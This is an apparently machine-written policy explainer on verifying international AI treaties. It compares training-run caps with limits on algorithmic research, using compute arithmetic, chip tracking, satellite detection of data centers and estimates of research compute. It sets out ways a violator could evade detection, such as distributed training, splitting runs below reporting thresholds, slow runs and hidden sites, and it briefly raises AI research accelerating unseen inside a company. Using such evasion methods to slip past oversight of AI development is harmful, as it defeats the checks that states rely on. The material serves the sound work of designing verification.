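# Why limits on software-only AI progress are harder to verify than caps on training runs

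## The two kinds of limit and what verifying them requires

A treaty to slow AI development could limit either training runs or research. A training-run cap forbids training a model with more than a stated amount of computation. A research limit restricts the search for better methods, for example by banning experiments on new training techniques or the use of AI systems to run them. Governments can verify a training-run cap in other countries more easily, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that outsiders can look for. A better method may start as an idea and a small experiment, and it can improve every later model without anyone building a larger data center.

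### The terms

Compute is the work that AI chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the customary unit of capacity, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common level of numerical accuracy in AI work. A thousand of them running at full speed for a day perform nearly 10^23. Training sets a model's internal numbers, its weights, by running large quantities of data through it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take those thousand chips about 46 days at full speed. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

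Developers also use compute to test ideas before they commit to a large run. For example, a researcher might train two small models, one with a new data filter and one without, and compare them. The operations used in such tests are called experiment compute. Successful tests lead to algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. If a new method lets a developer reach a capability with 10^23 operations instead of 10^24, every chip the developer owns becomes ten times as useful for reaching that capability.

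In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and counts the use of AI for any part of it as automation. Some of this work is already automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

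Software-only acceleration might occur if each improvement in AI software helped produce the next while the stock of chips stayed fixed. For example, a company that buys no new hardware could have its AI system find a training method that needs less compute, use that method to train a better system, and have the better system look for the next method.

Nobody knows how fast that loop would run. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, though shortages of compute could dampen it. Some workshop participants expected rapid progress toward very advanced systems, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the measurements conflicted. Tests by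 the AI company Anthropic put its own recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. If the loop is weak, a training-run cap would achieve most of a slowdown, and gaps in a research limit would matter little. If it is strong, the acceleration could continue inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act outside it, a possibility that Toner and colleagues take seriously.

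### What it means to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement above, defines it more exactly as any method that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is complying. To be justified, that confidence has to rest on evidence that would have looked different if the other party had cheated, not just on a government's choice to trust its rival.

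How much confidence a scheme can justify depends mainly on its chance of detecting a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States puts the probability of a forbidden Chinese project at 10%, and that an inspection that never gives false positives finds nothing. The probability falls to about 1% if the inspection had a 90% chance of catching such a project, but only to about 8% if it had a 20% chance.

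Detection also has to be fast. A method that exposes every violation after three years is useless if it is too late to respond after two. Each month a violation goes undetected shortens the response window, which is the time left to respond after discovery.

The third measure is the rate of false alarms. Suppose inspectors review a thousand research projects, one of which breaks the rules, and their method wrongly flags 1% of the compliant ones. They will open about ten baseless investigations and at most one justified one, and each will expose trade secrets or start a diplomatic quarrel. Inspectors can usually raise the chance of detection by treating more things as suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms.

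Verification also depends on whether the activity takes place in a declared facility, which is a data center whose owner has reported it to the verifying body and accepts monitoring. Inspectors have to determine what the chips in a declared facility are doing, but they first have to determine whether any undeclared facilities exist. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes undeclared facilities easier to search for by prohibiting large concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. Under such a rule, an inspector who finds a large hidden cluster has found a violation, whatever the cluster was computing. An equivalent rule for research is hard to imagine, short of a ban on unregistered researchers.

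Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

- **Secret state projects.** These may have hidden data centers and professional security, and the inspectors may not know that they exist.
- **Known companies.** OpenAI and DeepSeek are examples: very good at AI development, generally law-abiding, and easy to find.
- **Small groups of researchers.** Academics and others with few resources may carry on out of conviction. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through some new paradigm, if at all.

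Companies, secret state projects and small groups present inspectors with different problems. A company will probably declare its facilities, so inspectors must work out whether forbidden work is hidden among permitted work. A secret state project has to hide enough hardware to use what it learns. A small group has little to hide, but it can also do little with a discovery except pass it on. For now, inspectors could draw up a list of people to watch, since Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands. Automated AI research would make that list inadequate, because anyone who has a capable AI researcher can copy it.

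### The proposals

The most complete draft agreement, dated November 2025, is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that imposes both kinds of limit. To cap training runs, the coalition would forbid the largest and would approve and monitor a band of smaller ones. It would also limit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues expect to check the cap by locating chips and monitoring their use, and the research limit by interviews, whistleblowers and similar means. They believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it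 today, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

Plan A is a proposal for managing the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project who gives his own opinions, describes how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centers that each side may audit. Training then continues under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. Nobody has built this system, but its planners estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox,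 summarizing an interview about the plan, give a similar estimate, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that owners could declare.

In Plan A's scenario, most progress comes from more compute, while the two governments deliberately hold back algorithmic progress. They also require AI research to be public so that each side can see what the other is working on. Plan A therefore depends on its research limit at least as much as the MIRI draft does, even though it permits far more training.

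The signatories of a third text ask for much less. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not say what pacing would involve. IFP calls the term vague and has offered an interpretation. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from those activities to spreading existing AI more widely or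 to safety research. AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

IFP's version is a mild, conditional research limit. To know whether a company had crossed a threshold, an outsider would need to know what its AI systems were working on, which can't be learned from a count of its chips.

### Why a cap alone does not stop progress

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose limits on software progress as well as a cap on training runs, even though a cap alone would be easier to verify, because AI improves through algorithms and data as well as compute. What a training run yields depends roughly on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and a cap limits only the compute. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate, for illustration), after five years a run at the cap would match a run 32 times as large that used the old methods. Scher and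 colleagues accept that models trained at their own threshold will become more capable in this way, perhaps much more.

A cap on the size of single runs also doesn't limit how many runs a company can do. A company barred from training one enormous model could use all its chips for small experiments, and so speed up the research that makes the cap less effective.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve, but each reduction brings it closer to the amount of computing power that universities and ordinary firms own. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between parties who distrust each other can work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

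Not everyone thinks a research limit is indispensable. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithmic progress continue more slowly, and thinks that in many cases this alone would provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. That is one person's guess, and it concerns total compute, a much broader control than a cap on individual runs. Anyone who wants a longer delay, or who expects automated AI research to require little compute, would still need a research limit.

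### The argument and the reply to it

The case that a research limit is harder to verify than a training-run cap rests on four premises.

1. A large training run leaves a large physical signature, such as chip purchases, buildings, power draw and heat.
2. An algorithmic discovery need not leave one, because some discoveries come from reasoning and small experiments.
3. Others can copy progress cheaply once someone has made it, by reading about it, by hiring a person who knows it, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
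4. Permitted and forbidden research look alike from outside, since both occupy the same kind of people, chips and code.

An outside party therefore has less reason to be confident that a developer is complying with a research limit than with a cap. Violations of a research limit leave smaller traces, so inspectors are less likely to detect them. Late detection also does more harm, because ideas are easy to copy and inspectors can't take them back the way they can seize a cluster. And where lawful and unlawful work look the same, inspectors must either accept many false alarms or read the research itself.

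Limits on AI research are harder to verify than caps on training runs, but governments may still be able to verify them fairly well. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. He also acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

The main reply is that a new algorithm has no effect until someone uses it, which takes chips. Developers first have to find out whether it works at scale, and Scher notes reports from practitioners that many ideas that do well in small experiments then scale poorly. They also have to train a full model with it and run enough copies of that model to affect the world. If inspectors know where nearly all the chips are and what they are being used for, developers have nowhere to run a secret discovery undetected,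 and governments could tolerate a good deal of unseen research.

A defender of this reply can accept all four premises, since the reply disputes only how much they matter. But the reply holds only as long as a dangerous system requires more compute than a violator can hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a state that had hidden the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

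## What a large training run leaves for inspectors to see

To train a very large model, a developer has to buy chips, install them in a building with enough electricity and cooling, connect them to each other, and run them for months. The size of the run mostly determines how much of this an outsider can observe.

### The size of a run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each H100 achieves 40% of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second. Each chip then contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Assume also that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts with their servers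 and network switches, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

On these assumptions, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, needs about 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts. A run of 10^25 needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and a run of 10^24 needs about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts.

Sites big enough for the largest of these runs already exist. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, has 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and cost about $9 billion. Epoch based its estimates of power and capacity on satellite images, regulatory filings, and what it knows about the chips.

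### From the chip factory to the data center

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centers. A government can use five of them without the other country's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records, and financial intelligence. It needs permission for the next three, which are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, require changes to the chips themselves.

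Inspectors could start with chips, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in production. Inspectors at those factories could count new chips and follow them to their destinations. Customs officers could look for surges in imports, and banks could flag unusual purchases. American officials already do something similar under the Blue Lantern program, checking the buyers of exported defense equipment before and after shipment.

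Chips sold before an agreement are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. However, some chips have no known owner and could be hidden.

A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this would take new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting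 chips by hand and installing cameras.

Inspectors can also look for the data center itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives outsiders time to notice them. Teague and colleagues found that even an underwater data center would be easier to detect during construction than in operation. Once a site is built, analysts can measure its chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and work out how much power it can use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on how to do that analysis.

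Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a shipping container. They base the 10-megawatt figure on one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

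Electricity records could help inspectors find data centers, which draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A data center with private generators would not appear in a utility's records. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which might show up in infrared images. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising but acknowledge that a violator might put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

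Outsiders can learn least from the network. During training, chips constantly exchange model updates. This traffic would reveal the run, but it stays on cables inside the facility, and the traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular. Inspectors generally need to get inside to find out what the chips are doing.

### Inside a declared facility

A satellite image can show that a company has a 225-megawatt data center, but not whether the company uses it to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore need some form of compute accounting, in which the owner declares how the chips were used and shows that there is too little unaccounted-for chip time to hide a violation.

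A lower cap also makes this harder. A declared site with 200,000 H100s could do about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To prove that the site had stayed below a cap of 5 × 10^26, the owner would have to account for only about a fifth of those operations, compared with more than 98% under a cap of 10^25.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself:

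1. Security features in the chips record what each chip did.
2. Devices on the network intercept the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors measure things like power use, so that inspectors can compare them with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

Governments could quickly set up whistleblower programs and interviews, which need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The chip, network and sensor layers could provide stronger evidence, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, violators will probably be able to get around them until substantial further research is done. Nvidia set a modest precedent for such controls on chips by selling graphics chips that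 detect when someone is using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. Both conclusions can be true because access can often substitute for technology. For example, inspectors wouldn't need a tamper-proof chip if a government let them stay in a data center and have the power cut when they couldn't tell what its computers were doing.

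### What the proposed caps would require

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four set numerical thresholds. One of these is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, and the other three, all from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The remaining four proposals focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open: one by Wasil and colleagues, one by Scher and Thiergart, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and *Verification for International AI Governance*.

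The table converts each threshold into H100s and power. For limits on total operations, the conversion assumes the same 90-day run as above. For limits on operations per second, the table gives the size of a cluster whose chips could reach that speed.

| Limit | Proposal | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, banned above | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 320,000 | 450 MW |
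| 10^25 operations, banned above | *Building the Pause Button* | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^25 operations, license needed above | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^24 operations, banned above | Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^23 operations of post-training, banned above | Scher and colleagues | 32 | 45 kW |
| 10^22 operations, monitored above | Scher and colleagues | 3 | 4.5 kW |
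| 10^20 operations per second, banned above | *Keep the Future Human* | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 10^19 operations per second, banned above | *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10^18 operations per second, license needed above | *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 10^17 operations per second, license needed above | *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 0.14 MW |
| 16 H100-equivalents, registered above | Scher and colleagues | 16 | 22 kW |

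A 10-megawatt site, the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would hold about 7,000 H100s and could do roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A secret run above 10^27 would need about 45 times as much power, so other governments would have a good chance of spotting the site, at least if the chips were all in one place. A run just above 10^25 would fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably, and a run just above 10^24 would need a far smaller one. Governments can therefore check from outside that nobody has built a secret site big enough to break a high cap. To enforce a low cap, they need a registry of chip locations and inspectors who can check it.

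In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would usually matter more than the cap. A cluster at the limit of 10^19 operations per second, running at 40% utilization, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they thought a cap that was too high would be worse than one that was too low. To enforce it, they would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), including clusters too small for satellites to find.

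### Ways to make a run harder to see

A developer doesn't have to keep all its chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, while xAI trained Grok 3 in one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a government dividing a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government determined to cheat would do this even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

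A company could also divide a run among several cloud providers and keep each part below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank transfers to avoid money-laundering checks. It warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread across separate sites and found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed cap using clusters too small to require registration under the MIRI draft. The cost rises steeply with the size of the run, because the copies of a model trained at separate sites drift apart, and combining them wastes more of the work as their number grows. A government could cheaply evade the lowest proposed cap, but a run near 10^26 operations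 would cost it billions of dollars. The higher estimates are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with no more than 16 copies to runs with up to 250 times as many.

In response, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes changing MIRI's draft to also require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations, and any technician might reveal the operation. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, and finding one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

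This is a good reply for very large runs, which need many accomplices. For a run slightly above 10^24, a violator might need only a few hundred chips and a few trusted people, so detection would depend mostly on the chip registry. Rahman also considers chip tracking one of the best countermeasures, because distributed training wastes computing power and so requires more chips. He doubts that limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would help. Scher and Thiergart had thought it promising to restrict the connections between groups of declared chips so that they could carry a chatbot's answers but not training updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that training now needs only about a hundredth of the bandwidth, which makes such restrictions less useful.

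A violator could also hide a run by using fewer chips for longer. Spread over two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 400 chips, while a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would still need about 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts. This tactic therefore works much better under a low cap than under a high one.

Today, a company would rarely want to train one model for two years, because a competitor could start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a model by Epoch researchers to estimate that runs longer than about four and a half months aren't worthwhile at current rates of progress. He estimates that the limit would rise to about two years if a treaty greatly slowed progress. An effective treaty would therefore make it more attractive to cheat with a long, slow training run.

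Inspectors also have more time to find a longer run. If a secret project had a 3% chance of exposure each month (an invented figure), the chance would be 9% over three months and 52% over two years. A smaller project has fewer sites and costs less, so its monthly chance of exposure would probably be lower.

Developers can also improve a model after the main run. In post-training, they train it further, for example to make it better at writing code. They can also give it more computing time to think about each answer. Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that this can add new capabilities without another training run. Scher and Thiergart think governments might have to monitor inference if the weights of a dangerous model were public. People can already run small models on laptops.

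The proposals partly address this. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, but about 32 chips can do that much in 90 days. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for any change that increases a model's capabilities, whatever its size. To enforce that, inspectors would have to know what a change does, so the rule has much the same problem as a research limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a few closely monitored data centers. They also consider chips that can run models but not train them, which would take at least two years to develop and might be impossible. Daley still thinks governments can reasonably monitor training for now, because a large run can produce evidence before the model is finished.

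### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main objection is as much political as technical. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

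Daley thinks monitoring AI could lead to the same dispute, and that solving one verification problem could make another worse. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a Chinese declaration, American inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly China can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work. China might then provide less information, leaving the Americans less sure that it was complying. Washington opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which would make China worry more about spying. Better AI tools for analyzing the data wouldn't necessarily help, since they would also be better at extracting secrets from it.

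Daley proposes a monitoring system that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to check what information the system collects and passes on. He also wants rival governments to test such systems together before they negotiate a treaty. Similar joint work on monitoring nuclear tests took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

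Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could sit beside an AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work without revealing sensitive details. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This approach suits a cap on training runs because inspectors mainly need to know the total number of operations in a run, not how the developer's methods work. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether such a system could withstand a government determined to defeat it.

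## How much computing an algorithmic discovery needs

The more chips it takes to find a better method, the easier it would be for outsiders to detect AI research, but the evidence on how many it takes is mixed. Researchers used less computing power than a single server now provides to develop many of the methods behind large language models. Yet AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, partly because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

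### The cost of 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrict AI research, but he published all 36 estimates, so others can check them.

Barnett drew the list from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they build on. All 36 innovations concern pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. They include changes to a model's architecture, better ways to filter data, and techniques for dividing the work among many chips. He left out ideas that other researchers often cite but that neither developer used.

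For each innovation, he worked out the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips they were trained on. The Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, was among the innovations that needed the least compute. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations, including tests in which they varied one part of the design at a time. They trained every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

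The table gives six of Barnett's estimates. The last column converts the operations into time on eight H100s at 40% utilization.

| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Operations | Hardware used, in H100s | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Relates each word in a text to the others | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 | – |
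| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Tells the model the order of words | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 | 8 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against quantity of data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown | 1 year |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up the Transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2 days |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown | 4 years |

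Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible if governments had limited compute. Limiting the operations a researcher may use to the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have excluded only about half of the list. So would limiting the hardware a researcher may own to eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

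A cap on training runs would do even less. The lowest one proposed, the MIRI draft's ban on single runs above 10^24 operations, would by itself have permitted every experiment on Barnett's list. None of the 36 innovations took that many operations, and 24 of them took less than 10^22, where the draft's monitoring begins. Those figures are totals for all the experiments in a paper, so the individual runs were smaller still. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the estimate for training DeepSeek-R1.

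Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their developers already knew that the result would be the same, so they only had to run a few steps and measure the speed, rather than train a whole model. But five of the nine used hardware equivalent to between 16 and 480 H100s, because researchers need hundreds of chips to test a way of coordinating hundreds of chips. Inspectors would miss such a test if they only counted operations, but with a registry of chips they would at least know who had the hardware to run it.

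The hardware estimate is also weaker than the estimate of operations, because Barnett could not determine the hardware for 13 of the 36 innovations. Of those 13, 10 took more than 10^22 operations. Of the other 23, 14 used no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. If the 13 with unknown hardware relied on large clusters, as their operation counts suggest, a limit of eight H100s would have excluded more than half of the innovations.

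### Eight chips for four days

Suppose a small group has a budget of 10^21 operations, which would have covered half of the innovations. Eight H100s at 40% utilization perform 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would use up the budget in about 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes. A data center that satellites can reliably find uses about 900 times as much. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry price, would cost the group about $1,400.

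Eight H100s fit in one server, and the MIRI draft would not require the owner to register them, since its threshold is 16. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, enough for about 2.5 million clusters of this size. Scher considers such a cluster effectively undetectable. Although it is more than an ordinary consumer owns, he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. He did not study the problem in detail.

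Inspectors might still find some groups doing forbidden research. A group that rents chips leaves a record with the cloud company, and any member could report the others. But a university department that already owns a server and has a lawful use for it could start such research without buying, building or renting anything.

A group with the equivalent of eight H100s could not have produced all 18 of the innovations that took less than 10^21 operations. Six of them used more hardware than that, so only about 12 of the 36 fit both limits. The six are all ways of dividing work among many chips, so they are of little use to someone with a single server but useful to a developer preparing a very large run.

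### Rising costs

The experiments on Barnett's list became much larger between 2014 and 2024. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, he found that the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year and the speed of the hardware by a factor of 2.14. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in compute.

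None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fit under GPT-2's compute, so the claim that half of the innovations would fit applies mainly to older ones. Seven of the eight each took between 6.6 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 operations, which would occupy eight H100s for at least eight months.

If the trends continue until 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks limits at those levels could slow algorithmic progress. Those limits would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

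A thousand H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations and would draw 1.4 megawatts. Satellites could easily miss a site of that size, but its owner would have more than 60 times the number of chips that requires registration under the MIRI draft. If the computing needed for a discovery rises as projected, a good chip registry would make a typical research project much easier to find.

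However, the trend may not continue under an agreement. It reflects how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to test ideas on smaller models and abandon unpromising ideas earlier. They might also look for different kinds of innovation that need little compute. A research project in 2028 could then be much smaller than projected, and harder to detect.

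### Failed experiments and closed companies

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each paper. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so his count leaves out ideas that came to nothing and early attempts at those that worked. It also leaves out later papers that tested an innovation on larger models, and the earlier work it built on. He therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The researchers could have used less, so the figures are not a lower bound on the compute a discovery needed.

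The effect on detection depends on how often ideas fail. In a hypothetical case where one idea in ten succeeds and each test takes 10^21 operations, a group with eight H100s would need about 36 days for each success. If one in a hundred succeeded, the group could still use the same eight chips, but each success would take about a year.

The list leaves out unpublished methods, including most of those from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scale. It also leaves out post-training, which includes much of the recent work on reasoning. In the past, developers generally used far less compute for post-training than for pre-training, and post-training experiments may also have needed less compute. Barnett warns that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes.

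Company accounts give a better idea of the total cost because they include spending on failures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their research and development spending. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
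|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never released, so not all of it went into the search for better methods. The OpenAI figure is rough because Epoch AI took it from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to assume that the company spread its research costs over two years.

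Even so, total research compute is far greater than what the experiments on Barnett's list used. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs. If an H100 cost $2 an hour and ran at 20% utilization, a low rate chosen because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, that money would have paid for about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Barnett's count for all 36 innovations together is roughly a thousandth of that.

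One explanation is that discoveries really do take a lot of compute, and published experiments are a small part of the work behind them. Epoch AI says experiments account for most of the companies' compute spending partly because testing whether an algorithm works at scale often takes a lot of compute. Another explanation is that OpenAI was in a race, so trying everything at once made sense if it saved a few months. MiniMax managed on less than 3% of OpenAI's budget, although it could also learn from what OpenAI and others had already tried. The spending figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They show how much compute a rich company uses when it is in a hurry, whereas a treaty violator might have fewer chips and more time.

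These shares show how little of a company's research a training-run cap would reach. If they are right, OpenAI could have canceled every final training run in 2024 and still used about 90% of its research compute.

### Measuring a method's value at different scales

An eight-chip cluster is enough to show that a new method improves a small model, but not to test the method directly on a model trained with a million times as much compute.

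Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method uses an amount of compute C to train a model, and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. For example, if f(C) is 5 when C is 10^20 operations, the new method needs 2 × 10^19 operations to match the old one.

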